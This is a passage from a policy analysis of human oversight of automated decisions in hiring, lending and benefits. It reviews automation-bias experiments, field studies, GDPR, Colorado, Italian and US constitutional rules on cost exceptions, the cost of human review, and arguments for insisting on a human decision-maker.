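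Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks the recruiters interfered too much, because the better system would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. The results support his view. Per 100 applications, the system alone would have made 15 errors, while the recruiters who used it made about 26. They must therefore have reversed at least 11 of its 85 correct recommendations, or about one in eight, and more if they corrected any of its errors. The recruiters with the perfect system knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, but still got about 15% of applications wrong.

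Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters given the better system read that it had made "a few mistakes", while those given the weaker one read that it had made "some mistakes", which may have made them more watchful.

The recruiters had to guess mathematical ability from a short profile, a task that suits statistics. A manager who can open a leave file that the attendance system cannot read has a much better chance of finding a real error. More experienced recruiters made better use of the weaker system than less experienced recruiters did, but they gained less from the perfect system because they trusted their own judgement too often.

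### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model of why people stop checking. A system gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* measures how precise the system is. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, the chance that this one is good is

*p* × *s*^(*a*−1) / [*p* × *s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)].

Suppose half of all candidates are good and this one scores 0.8. If *a* is 2, the candidate has an 80% chance of being good, so a recruiter who accepts her without checking has a 20% chance of being wrong. If *a* is 4, that chance falls to about 1.5%. The recruiter checks only when the chance of being wrong outweighs the effort of checking. If she considers that effort as bad as a 10% chance of being wrong, she checks the candidate when *a* is 2 but not when *a* is 4 and the system is more precise.

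In the model, a recruiter checks every applicant if the system is useless and has no need to check any if it is perfect. Between these extremes, she skips checks that would occasionally have found an error, so her decisions can get worse as the system improves. Checking always reveals the truth in the model, but it did not for the recruiters in the experiment. The model also leaves out the applicant, who is harmed by a mistake, while the recruiter has to do the work of checking. An employer can make checking more worthwhile for the recruiter by allowing more time for each file.

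Reviewers also get less practice at spotting errors when the system makes fewer of them. A loan officer who handles 40 files a week sees about two errors a week if the system is wrong 5% of the time. If it is wrong in one case in 1,000, she sees one about every 25 weeks, so she has little practice at recognizing errors and good reason to expect none. Faas and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate systems left overseers feeling useless. The 30% catch rate in the first table is therefore probably too high for its last row.

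### Evidence from real workplaces

Field studies avoid artificial tasks, but they rarely show whether a particular override was right. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An earlier abstract of the paper puts the number of workplaces at 131. According to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, managers learned whether the test placed an applicant in the highest, middle or lowest group, but could still hire whom they liked.

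After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. But among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at output per hour in some of the firms, and thought it unlikely that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Their best explanation is that the managers were partly biased or mistaken. The study compares managers, so it does not show that every override was wrong. It also measures what the employer gained, which is little evidence of whether applicants were treated fairly.

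Polish job centres, by contrast, rarely overrode their computer system. From 2014, it used a short questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff changed the result in fewer than one case in 100. They probably missed some errors, because a short questionnaire is unlikely to have placed 99% of people correctly, but the figure alone doesn't prove this because nobody knows how many people were put in the wrong group.

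The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has also suggested 100 candidates for each job, though recruiters may ignore its suggestions. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They calculated how likely women in the database were to be selected compared with men, as a ratio where 1 means equally likely.

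| How candidates were selected | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human involved | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at them: candidates from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters: candidates they then found themselves | 0.88 |
| The same recruiters: everyone they contacted | 0.85 |

In their normal work, professional recruiters who used a real AI system roughly halved its bias towards men and contacted a more balanced group than those who ignored it.

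However, recruiters chose when to skip the recommendations, so the jobs where they skipped them may have differed from the jobs where they used them. Jobindex also doesn't know who got the jobs, so it can't tell whether the balanced lists were accurate. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so they may not have been correcting for gender on purpose.

Different working conditions may explain why the Danish recruiters resisted bias better than the participants in the American experiment. The American participants saw names that signalled race and had to choose from five CVs, while the Danish recruiters could search for other candidates. A loan officer who can only accept or reject a recommendation is in a situation more like that of the American participants.

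Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise.

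The experiment doesn't show whether people correct AI errors, because recruiters based their decisions on the applicant's performance, not on an AI recommendation. More offers also don't necessarily mean better decisions. The experiment does show that an employer can use AI to collect evidence and leave the judgement to a person. That person has no recommendation to copy but still depends on the AI to ask the right questions.

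### What newer research has changed

Researchers doubted human oversight before most of these studies appeared. Ben Green's 2022 review of policies that require it found that they rely on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He warned that such policies help agencies justify flawed systems and avoid responsibility for the harm they cause.

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred experiments. They found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, as Wilson and colleagues report in *Humanwashing*. Working together led to losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the person, and to increase it when the AI was not.

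Collins notes that a good algorithm usually improves a person's decisions, but that the person still does worse than the algorithm alone. A bank whose officers used to decide without a model may therefore see fewer errors after it gives them one, and fewer still if they stop overriding it.

In the research from 2025 and 2026, the American hiring experiment shows that people can closely follow a biased system even when they don't share its preference. In the Danish study, recruiters and AI together did better than either alone, unlike the average result, but they did so on gender balance, not on accuracy.

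Most of this evidence comes from systems weaker than today's. Software engineers built Dell'Acqua's two imperfect algorithms in a 2020 study. The European researchers trained their models on 528 people, and the American firms used a simple job test. Jobindex did not retrain its recommender during the study. The American hiring experiment depends less on how good AI was at the time, because the researchers invented the advice. However, they based its milder bias on older language models.

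As systems improve, officers are likely to help only when they have evidence that the model lacks. A newer model can also write a fluent justification for a wrong recommendation, and none of these studies tested whether people would notice the error.

### Do the remedies work?

A decision-maker could record her own view before she sees the system's output, so that the output cannot influence that view. None of these experiments tested this directly. The European researchers came closest. They asked the professionals beforehand which characteristics they valued and showed them a summary of their answers, but those who used the generic model still took on its bias.

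Dell'Acqua's figures suggest how much this remedy could achieve. Suppose a recruiter judges 72 of every 100 applications correctly, the AI judges 85 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 35 applications, and the AI will be right on about 24 of those. The recruiter's accuracy will be 72% if she always keeps her own view and 85% if she always defers to the AI, in which case her own view adds nothing. To do better than 85%, she has to recognise the 11 or so disagreements in which she is right, and writing down her view first doesn't help her identify them.

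**Explanations.** The European professionals could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. In one example, the screen showed two minus signs next to "Female", yet the professionals who used that model still chose fewer women. *No Thoughts Just AI* cites studies in which explanations made people less likely to follow bad advice, but the effect depended on the type of explanation. Explanations also seemed more useful when the task was difficult.

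**Warnings and training.** The European researchers' warning about discrimination did not prevent it. In the American experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and social status, like those employers use in bias training. They were up to 13 percentage points more likely to favour candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

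Dutch research is slightly more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, found that members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. They did not find this among 1,345 civil servants. They tested the civil servants shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. Neither group followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

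**Seeded errors.** Planted mistakes can test staff, and they might also keep staff alert by making errors less rare. An officer who would otherwise see one error in 25 weeks could see one every week. None of these experiments tested whether this works. Dell'Acqua's recruiters practised on eight applications with AI and feedback, so those with the better system would have seen about one mistake before the real task began. However, he did not compare them with recruiters who had no practice.

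Planting errors could also make people too suspicious of the system. In the example of 10,000 cases, if planting errors raised the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse from 1% to 2%, it would add 95 errors. To make up for that, people would have to catch 49% of the system's errors instead of 30%.

An organisation can use **selective referral**, sending people only the cases in which they are most likely to help. Suppose the system in the example proposes 2,000 refusals, which include 300 of its 500 errors. If people decide only those 2,000 cases, and still catch 30% of the errors and wrongly reverse 5% of the correct outcomes, they correct 90 errors and add 85. The total is then 495 errors, compared with 825 when people decide all 10,000 cases, and a person still decides every proposed refusal.

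The system can also select cases in which it has too little evidence. Alsayed (2026) tested this in *When AI Should Not Decide* by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, a recent but small model, assess 216 invented interview answers under different rules. Alsayed compared the model's recommendations with reference answers that AI had helped produce.

| Rule for holding an answer back | Answers held back | Disagreements among the rest |
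|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence in the answer | 16 | 9 |
| The same, plus checks on quotations and consistency | 32 | 7 |
| A score in the middle of the scale | 62 | 3 |

Holding back more answers left fewer disagreements but took more and more human work. The consistency check compared the model's recommendations on differently worded versions of the same answer. It held back 11 answers that had passed the other checks, and the model's recommendation had agreed with the reference for ten of them. At the rates in the earlier example, a person deciding those 11 cases would on average correct 0.3 errors and introduce 0.5.

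No people took part in this test, so it did not measure how well human reviewers would handle the cases sent to them. Even under the strictest rule, three of the answers the model did not hold back differed from the reference, and nobody would have reviewed them.

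## Which rules let cost, volume or speed excuse an organisation?

Organisations often say they leave decisions to software because having people decide more cases takes time and money. Laws differ on whether this is an acceptable reason. Some rules require a person regardless of the number of cases, while Colorado's new statute makes human review depend on what is reasonable for the business. The GDPR and the US Constitution fall between these, allowing volume or cost to be considered in some circumstances.

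### Rules with no cost exception

The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make each decision to close a worker's account, even if the platform closes thousands a month. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems, so having too few may itself be a breach. Italy's Article 41 has no cost exception for the decisions it covers, and an employer cannot make a void dismissal valid by showing that its managers were busy.

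Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must likewise offer human review on request, however many people ask. Article 12 makes the review free and normally gives the organisation a month to respond, which it can extend by up to two months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary. The organisation may refuse a request that is clearly unfounded or excessive, for instance because the same person keeps repeating it.

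Cost can still affect how well people make these decisions, because the rules rarely say how long a decision should take. Cigna's doctors signed every denial, spending 1.2 seconds on each. A business that must keep a person in the process can save almost as much by giving that person less time as by removing them. A ban on cost exceptions therefore protects people only if the rule also sets a standard for the decision.

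### Colorado's "commercially reasonable" review

Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 did not mention cost. It would have let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if "technically feasible". Almost any review would meet that condition, since it requires only a person and a file. The Act made an exception for appeals that would not be in the person's best interest, such as when a delay might endanger their life.

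Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) explains that the replacement, SB 26-189, dropped the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. The new law kept the right to human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". ZwillGen thinks this may let businesses limit appeals when they make too many decisions to review individually.

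American commercial law already uses the phrase "commercially reasonable". A lender's sale of a repossessed car must meet this standard, for example, and the lender can usually show that it does by following car dealers' normal practice. The same approach would work badly for human review, because if no online lender in Colorado reviewed its refusals, each could point to the others as evidence of normal practice. It would make more sense to ask what a review would cost the particular lender and what the applicant stands to lose.

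The words "to the extent" suggest that a business that cannot afford to spend an hour on each review may still have to spend ten minutes.

Rules from the state's attorney general could settle some of these questions. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, so an applicant who is denied a review cannot sue under it. If a violation can be fixed, the business normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general acts, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. After that, the penalty can reach $20,000 per violation, and each consumer counts separately. A lender that wrongly denied 100 reviews would risk $2 million, far more than the reviews would have cost.

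xAI's pending lawsuit could still delay or block the statute, which would leave a rejected borrower in Colorado with only her rights under federal law.

### When is automation "necessary" for a contract?

The GDPR's contract exception allows a solely automated decision that is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. A lending decision is always necessary in one sense, because a bank cannot lend without making one, but the bank may be able to make it without relying on software alone.

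Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 are stricter. Under them, an organisation must show that this kind of automated processing is necessary. It is not necessary if another effective method would intrude less on people's privacy.

Under the guidelines, volume can be enough to excuse an organisation. In their example, a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a position may find it practically impossible to identify suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications.

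The example concerns irrelevant applications, such as those from people without a required licence. It does not clearly cover a ranking that rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, many of whom could do the job. Having someone review all 1,000 applications would also be tedious but possible, since at three minutes each it would take 50 hours.

The guidelines also do not say that saving money is enough. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in Article 6 of the GDPR. It held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's purpose and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. The Court was not interpreting Article 22, but its reasoning would make it hard for a bank to argue that automation is necessary because loan officers are expensive.

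### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove much of this difficulty for organisations by letting the contract exception apply even when a person could have made the decision. The proposal is part of a package of changes to data law, separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in 2026.

A paper from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, reproduces the recital that explains the change. Under that recital, it would not matter that "the decision could also be taken by a human". If several automated systems were equally effective, the organisation would have to use the least intrusive one. It would compare only automated systems, so a bank would never have to consider whether a loan officer would be a better choice.

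The woman who applied for €8,000 might currently win by arguing that the bank had enough staff to consider her application and did not need to automate the refusal. The Commission's wording would make that argument irrelevant. She would keep her right to human review on request, but the article would no longer come close to requiring a human decision for ordinary loans.

The Commission's stated aim was legal certainty. Lenders and employers do not know how many applications make automation necessary, and the 2018 guidelines give only one example. The Commission removed the need to decide how many are enough, but a rule could also provide certainty by setting a number or by listing the decisions that software may make.

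The EU's data protection authorities objected to the change, and the Council has changed its position on it more than once. *Datenschutz-Reform* reports that the Council's first draft, in February 2026, removed the proposal. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

A milder version of the amendment appeared in April. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the article would keep the prohibition and the existing exceptions. The new recital would say that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made another way.

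A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override it. This one could have a large effect, because the article uses only the word "necessary" and a court could follow the recital without contradicting it. A court could also read the recital more narrowly, as leaving in place the test in the 2018 guidelines, which is whether an effective and less intrusive method exists. That reading would change little, because the guidelines never required an organisation to prove that no person could make the decision.

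Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports a further revision on 27 May, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) introduces another in June. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. A summary by SCL covers topics including research, pseudonymised data and security breaches, but does not mention Article 22. The April text therefore indicates what governments were willing to consider, but may not match what they finally agreed.

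The rules for applicants have not changed yet, so an organisation still has to show that automation is necessary under the existing article. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February. The two institutions must then negotiate a common text.

### How recruitment escaped Italy's rule

Italy's legislators made a similar concession for recruitment, excluding the search for and selection of candidates. Dagnino attributes the exclusion to requests made while parliament was gathering evidence. He calls it a pragmatic choice, because recruitment is one of the main uses of AI and early users have tended not to involve people in it.

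The exclusion therefore favoured an existing practice. An employer does not have to show that it received too many applications to read. Under Article 41, software may reject 35 of 40 applicants, even if a manager could read all 40 applications in an afternoon. Article 22 of the GDPR still protects those 35 people, because it would be hard to argue that automation is necessary for so few applications. If the EU relaxed the meaning of "necessary", they could lose that protection too.

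Employees would be in a better position. Dagnino sees the decree as a possible barrier against the EU's plans to simplify its rules. The GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employment, so Italy could probably keep requiring a person to decide on dismissals even if Article 22 became weaker.

### What the US Constitution allows

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away someone's liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court has decided several times whether an agency can skip a procedure because it is slow or expensive.

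In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), people in New York who were losing their welfare payments could object in writing beforehand, but could get a hearing only after the payments had stopped. The state wanted to save money and staff time. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits. It thought officials could limit the expense by holding hearings promptly and using their staff well.

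The Court also required the decision-maker to be impartial, to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing, and to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence used.

*Stanley v. Illinois* (1972) is closer to the problem of scoring people. Peter Stanley had lived on and off with the mother of his children for 18 years, but they had never married. When she died, Illinois took the children into care without asking whether he was a good father, because state law presumed that unmarried fathers were unfit. That presumption might have been wrong about Stanley even if it was right about most unmarried fathers. The Court ruled that he was entitled to a hearing. It acknowledged that "procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized determination", but said the Constitution had higher values than speed and efficiency.

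*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gave cost more weight. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. He argued that, like the New Yorkers, he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would help; and
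- the government's interests, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, that medical reports are usually reliable, and that he could have a full hearing later and recover what he was owed. It added that cost alone does not settle the question, but that a safeguard can cost more than it is worth. The dissent said that because of the delay, the family had lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

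These cases were about when someone should get a hearing. Everyone assumed that a person would conduct it, and the courts did not decide whether software may make the final decision. The rulings bind only the government, so they do not help someone turned down by a private bank or employer.

Even so, the *Mathews* test is a sensible way to assess automated benefit decisions. Michigan's fraud accusations depended on what claimants knew and intended, the penalties were severe, and the system was usually wrong. These facts favour a human decision, whatever it costs. The case for a human decision is much weaker when a program stops a payment because the recipient has written to say she no longer wants it.

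### Waivers for federal agencies

American federal agencies can also release themselves from some of the duties in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. These duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must ensure suitable human oversight of these systems and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

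An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks, then find in writing that following the practice would make people less safe or less well protected overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Cost is not one of the grounds for a waiver. But an agency with a backlog of a million claims could argue that, at that volume, human review would bring its work to a halt. The official who grants the waiver also works for the agency that benefits from it. She must report the waiver to OMB but does not need outside approval.

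A waiver releases the agency only from the memorandum. It would not override a statute that requires an official to decide, and a person whose benefits stopped could still rely on *Goldberg* and *Mathews*. It also does not cover state agencies, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance.

### What does a human decision cost?

Arguments about cost rarely include figures. Suppose a lender's software proposes 10,000 refusals a month, and a loan officer spends ten minutes on each before it takes effect. That takes about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly eleven full-time officers working 150 hours each. At €40 an hour, this costs about €67,000 a month, or under €7 a decision.

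The table shows how many full-time decision-makers an organisation would need at other volumes and speeds.

| Refusals per month | 3 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 11 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 111 | 333 |
| **Cost per refusal** | **€2** | **€6.67** | **€20** |

The cost of each refusal depends on how long an officer spends on it, not on the number of cases. A lender with ten times as many refusals needs ten times as many officers, but it probably also has about ten times as many customers to pay for them. So volume alone is a weak excuse for a business that chose to grow.

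These figures leave out training, managers and office space. Doubling the cost to allow for them gives about €13 a refusal, still less than 0.2% of an €8,000 loan. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have cost about €1 million at €40 an hour, or €3.33 each, while some patients faced bills of hundreds of dollars.

The result is different for very small sums. Suppose a shop pays a lender 4% of the price when a customer buys €60 shoes in instalments. The lender earns €2.40, so a ten-minute decision by a person would cost more than the lender earns on two such sales. If the law required a person to decide every refusal, the lender might stop offering credit for small purchases.

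In recruitment, the number of jobs matters as much as the number of applicants. Reading 50,000 applications for three minutes each would take 2,500 hours and cost €100,000. That is €200 per hire for an employer filling 500 jobs, which few could call impossible, but €100,000 per hire for an employer filling one. The example in the European guidelines involves only one open position, which is the situation where it is most convincing.

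The number of mistakes the money prevents also matters. The next table assumes 10,000 proposed refusals, ten minutes spent on each, and decision-makers who catch 30% of the wrong ones.

| Share of refusals that are wrong | Wrong refusals corrected | Cost of each correction |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 450 | €148 |
| 5% | 150 | €444 |
| 1% | 30 | €2,222 |
| 0.1% | 3 | €22,222 |

Few people would object to paying €444 to stop a family from wrongly losing its income, but many would object to paying that much to correct a refusal of credit for shoes. The table also shows why the cost argument becomes stronger as systems improve. But it makes human decision-makers look better than they are, because it leaves out the correct refusals that they wrongly reverse.

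Human review on request is much cheaper. If 5% of the 10,000 people ask for a review and each review takes ten minutes, the lender needs about 83 hours a month, or roughly half of one employee's time. That costs around €3,300, or 33 cents for each person refused. A large lender in Colorado with similar costs would struggle to show that this was commercially unreasonable.

That could change if many more people appealed. An AI assistant can now write an appeal in seconds and could do so automatically after every refusal. If 60% of people appealed, reviews would take 1,000 hours a month. Businesses would then have a better argument for limiting reviews, though the extra appeals might also uncover mistakes that nobody used to challenge.

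Speed is a weaker excuse than cost. A lender that promises an answer within seconds cannot have an officer read every application first, but it could let software approve loans immediately and hold proposed refusals until an officer can review them. Applicants whom the officer also refuses lose little by waiting, and any she approves get a loan that the software would have denied them. In the EU, the automatic approvals might still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

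The strongest argument for an exception is a sudden surge that nobody could have planned for. If the 10,000 refusals became 330,000 in a month, as unemployment claims in some states did during the pandemic, the organisation would need about 367 decision-makers instead of eleven. Even with unlimited money, it could not hire and train them in time. In 2020 Congress responded to the surge in claims by letting states hire temporary staff and rehire retired employees without the usual merit procedures. This temporarily relaxed the rules on who could process claims, but did not let software make the decisions.

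## Are there good reasons to insist on a human when the system is cheaper, faster or more accurate?

A human-decision requirement costs organisations money, but a more serious objection is that it can hurt applicants, claimants and workers. The argument goes like this:

1. People are owed the most accurate and consistent decision available.
2. For some decisions, a system provides it.
3. A person who can change the system's answers will, on balance, make them worse.
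4. A human-decision requirement therefore harms the people it is meant to protect.

The argument needs its third premise, though people who make the argument often leave it out. If a bank's loan officers never changed an outcome, their reviews would waste money and time but wouldn't make any decision less accurate. The experiments on hiring and lending support the premise mainly for systems that are already very accurate.

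Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, develops the argument for government decisions that grant benefits or impose penalties. One study he cites estimated that if an algorithm instead of judges decided which domestic violence defendants to release, the share who reoffended would fall from 20% to 10%. He also reports that differences between federal judges grew sharply after 2005, when the US Supreme Court let them depart from sentencing guidelines that had bound them. One study found that a defendant could get six more months for being assigned to a harsh judge, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The guidelines were written rules, not AI, but the judges' new freedom resembled a power to override an AI system.

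Huq accepts that many government systems are badly flawed, but he thinks the law should push agencies to improve them. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that does not rely on flawed data, meets the industry's usual standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his conclusion more broadly, as a right to better decisions from either humans or machines.

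### What is the system accurate about?

Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the decision itself. A bank that asks whether a woman will repay €8,000 can check its predictions against what borrowers later do. An employer who asks which applicant would be the best colleague has no such check, and may buy a system that accurately predicts something easier to measure, such as who will stay for two years.

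Huq partly agrees. He would not use a machine for decisions that involve moral judgement, or where the quality that matters can't be measured, even indirectly, which critics say is a problem with software for evaluating teachers. The second premise is therefore much safer for predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan than for judging whether a benefit claimant meant to deceive the agency. AI has improved a great deal since Huq wrote, so the premise now holds for more decisions, but a better model doesn't help an agency that never finds out which decisions were right.

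The first premise also needs care because, as Huq points out, American law entitles people to a process that keeps mistakes across many cases to an acceptable level, not to a correct decision in every case. In the case of Catherine Taylor, a welfare applicant whom a system refused because of false information in its records, he says the main question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it was wrong about her.

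That is hard to accept for someone in Catherine Taylor's position. Huq replies that letting everyone in her position appeal to a person could produce more mistakes than it corrects, because people who were rightly refused will appeal too. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and 100 appeal. Suppose also that reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see and 6% of the correct ones.

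| Who appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrongly refused, 95 rightly refused | 4 | 6 | 52 |
| 30 wrongly refused, 70 rightly refused | 24 | 4 | 30 |

The first row shows what happens if people who were wrongly refused are no more likely to appeal than anyone else. Huq expects money, education and social class to influence who appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines wealthy parents getting their children's deservedly low grades raised.

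His worry is fair, but an agency could reasonably prefer the result in the first row, even with two more errors overall. Four people get an income they were entitled to, while six get money they should not have had. The agency could also raise the share of appeals that are justified by telling people which facts it relied on, since someone who sees a stranger's debt on the list has an obvious reason to object.

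### Waiting for a person

Slow human decisions can also harm applicants. In the lecture *Information Law and Automated Governance*, Sales (2023), a UK Supreme Court judge, observes that faster automated decisions can benefit people waiting for an answer.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and its staff can decide 500. Software could correctly approve 700 immediately. If a person must decide every claim, the queue grows by 500 a week, and after ten weeks a new claimant faces a ten-week wait. With the software, most of those waiting would have been paid on the first day. If people decide only the 300 claims that the software marks for refusal, there is no queue.

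Delay is a strong argument against requiring a person to make every decision, but a much weaker one against requiring a person only for adverse decisions.

Slowness can also protect people. Huq notes that a right to a human decision makes government power more expensive to use, so officials use it less. Whether that is good depends on what they use it for. Australians would have been better off if Robodebt had moved only as fast as its staff could work, but delay does not help people waiting for food assistance.

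### Individual justice

One reply to the accuracy argument is that people deserve to have their own case considered, however well a system performs on average. Reuben Binns calls this idea individualised justice in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). In later work, as Green summarises it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Binns argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis.

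Huq answers that people generalise too. A loan officer who distrusts applicants with short employment histories relies on a pattern, just as a model does, and a model can also use facts about the individual. This answer has become stronger since 2020 because a language model can read a letter explaining that the applicant started a permanent job three weeks ago, while older scoring models could use only the fields on a form.

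Huq sees a problem with using statistics to blame someone for a past act. He imagines a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, in another room, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend who looks at the screen has a different kind of evidence, because what she sees depends on its colour at that moment.

Suppose an agency penalises every claimant with a certain pattern of payments, and 90% of them have committed fraud. The other 10% are honest but would have been penalised whatever they did. Huq adds that such penalties do not deter anyone, since a claimant with the pattern gains nothing by being honest. This is a good reason to demand evidence about the particular claimant, but it does not by itself show that a human must weigh that evidence.

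The case for a human is stronger when the rules require judgment. If a benefit goes to everyone with an income below €1,000 a month, an official must refuse someone with €1,001, just as software would. But when an agency may stop a benefit because someone missed an appointment "without good cause", somebody has to decide whether a sick dog is a good cause. Even complete information about the dog may not settle that, because there is no rule to apply.

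Individual justice therefore supports a human decision before a refusal that depends on a judgement of this kind. It does not require one in every case, and gives little reason to have a person check a routine approval. An appeal may be enough if the person affected can safely wait and knows which fact the system missed. The warehouse worker whose attendance system could not access the record of her approved leave might not know that this was the problem, so she would need someone to review her case before she lost her job.

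### Could the decision-maker be in the applicant's place?

If human decision-makers are valuable only because they notice things that machines miss, the case for them weakens as models improve. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) anticipated this in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* and looked for a reason to keep human decision-makers that would hold however good the models became.

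One argument for insisting on a human is that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror who knows she could one day be a defendant should see the accused as someone whose place she might have been in. A machine cannot be a defendant, so on this view it should not be a juror until it can be, however good its verdicts are.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that this exchange of roles matters because of what it achieves, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the point is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept for themselves, elected representatives who live under the same rules could limit what a system may do. On this view, we need role-reversibility because judges are human, so the requirement might not apply to machines.

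*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that being able to trade places makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Huq had already objected that nobody has a right to mercy, because it is a favour. That is true of any particular act of mercy, but a claimant might still want a decision-maker who is capable of it. An agency can write leniency into software, for example by forgiving every first missed appointment, but that rule does not help someone whose second missed appointment deserved forgiveness.

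Role-reversibility is an idea about how citizens should govern each other, so it applies most naturally to courts and public agencies. It is less clear why a private bank owes an applicant a decision-maker who might one day need a loan. Some human decision-makers would also satisfy role-reversibility poorly. A wealthy official could in theory apply for food assistance, but may find it hard to imagine doing so. Cigna's doctors could all become patients, but that did not make them open the files.

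The comparison with juries also suggests limiting the requirement for a human decision to contested cases. American defendants who plead guilty give up the right to a jury trial, so juries hear only contested cases, but they hear them before any punishment begins. A benefits agency could similarly tell claimants about a proposed refusal and, if they object, have an official decide while any existing payments continue. This would protect claimants less than a human decision in every adverse case, but more than an appeal after the money has stopped. It would fail people who never open the letter, as happened with many of those accused by Michigan's system.

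### Accountability and the moral crumple zone

A person can answer for a decision in ways that software cannot. She can explain herself, apologise, lose her job or be sued. The worry is that if a bank lets software refuse loans, nobody will be responsible for the refusals.

But a person can be responsible for a decision without making it. A bank's chief executive answers for thousands of loans she has never seen, and the bank can be liable for unlawful refusals whether software or an officer made them. Sales points out that an automated process can be programmed to leave a good audit trail, which may give a court more information than an officer's memory. Accountability requires someone to be answerable for every decision, including approvals, but that person could be the executive who chose the system. When someone contests a decision, accountability also requires a person with the power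 to change it.

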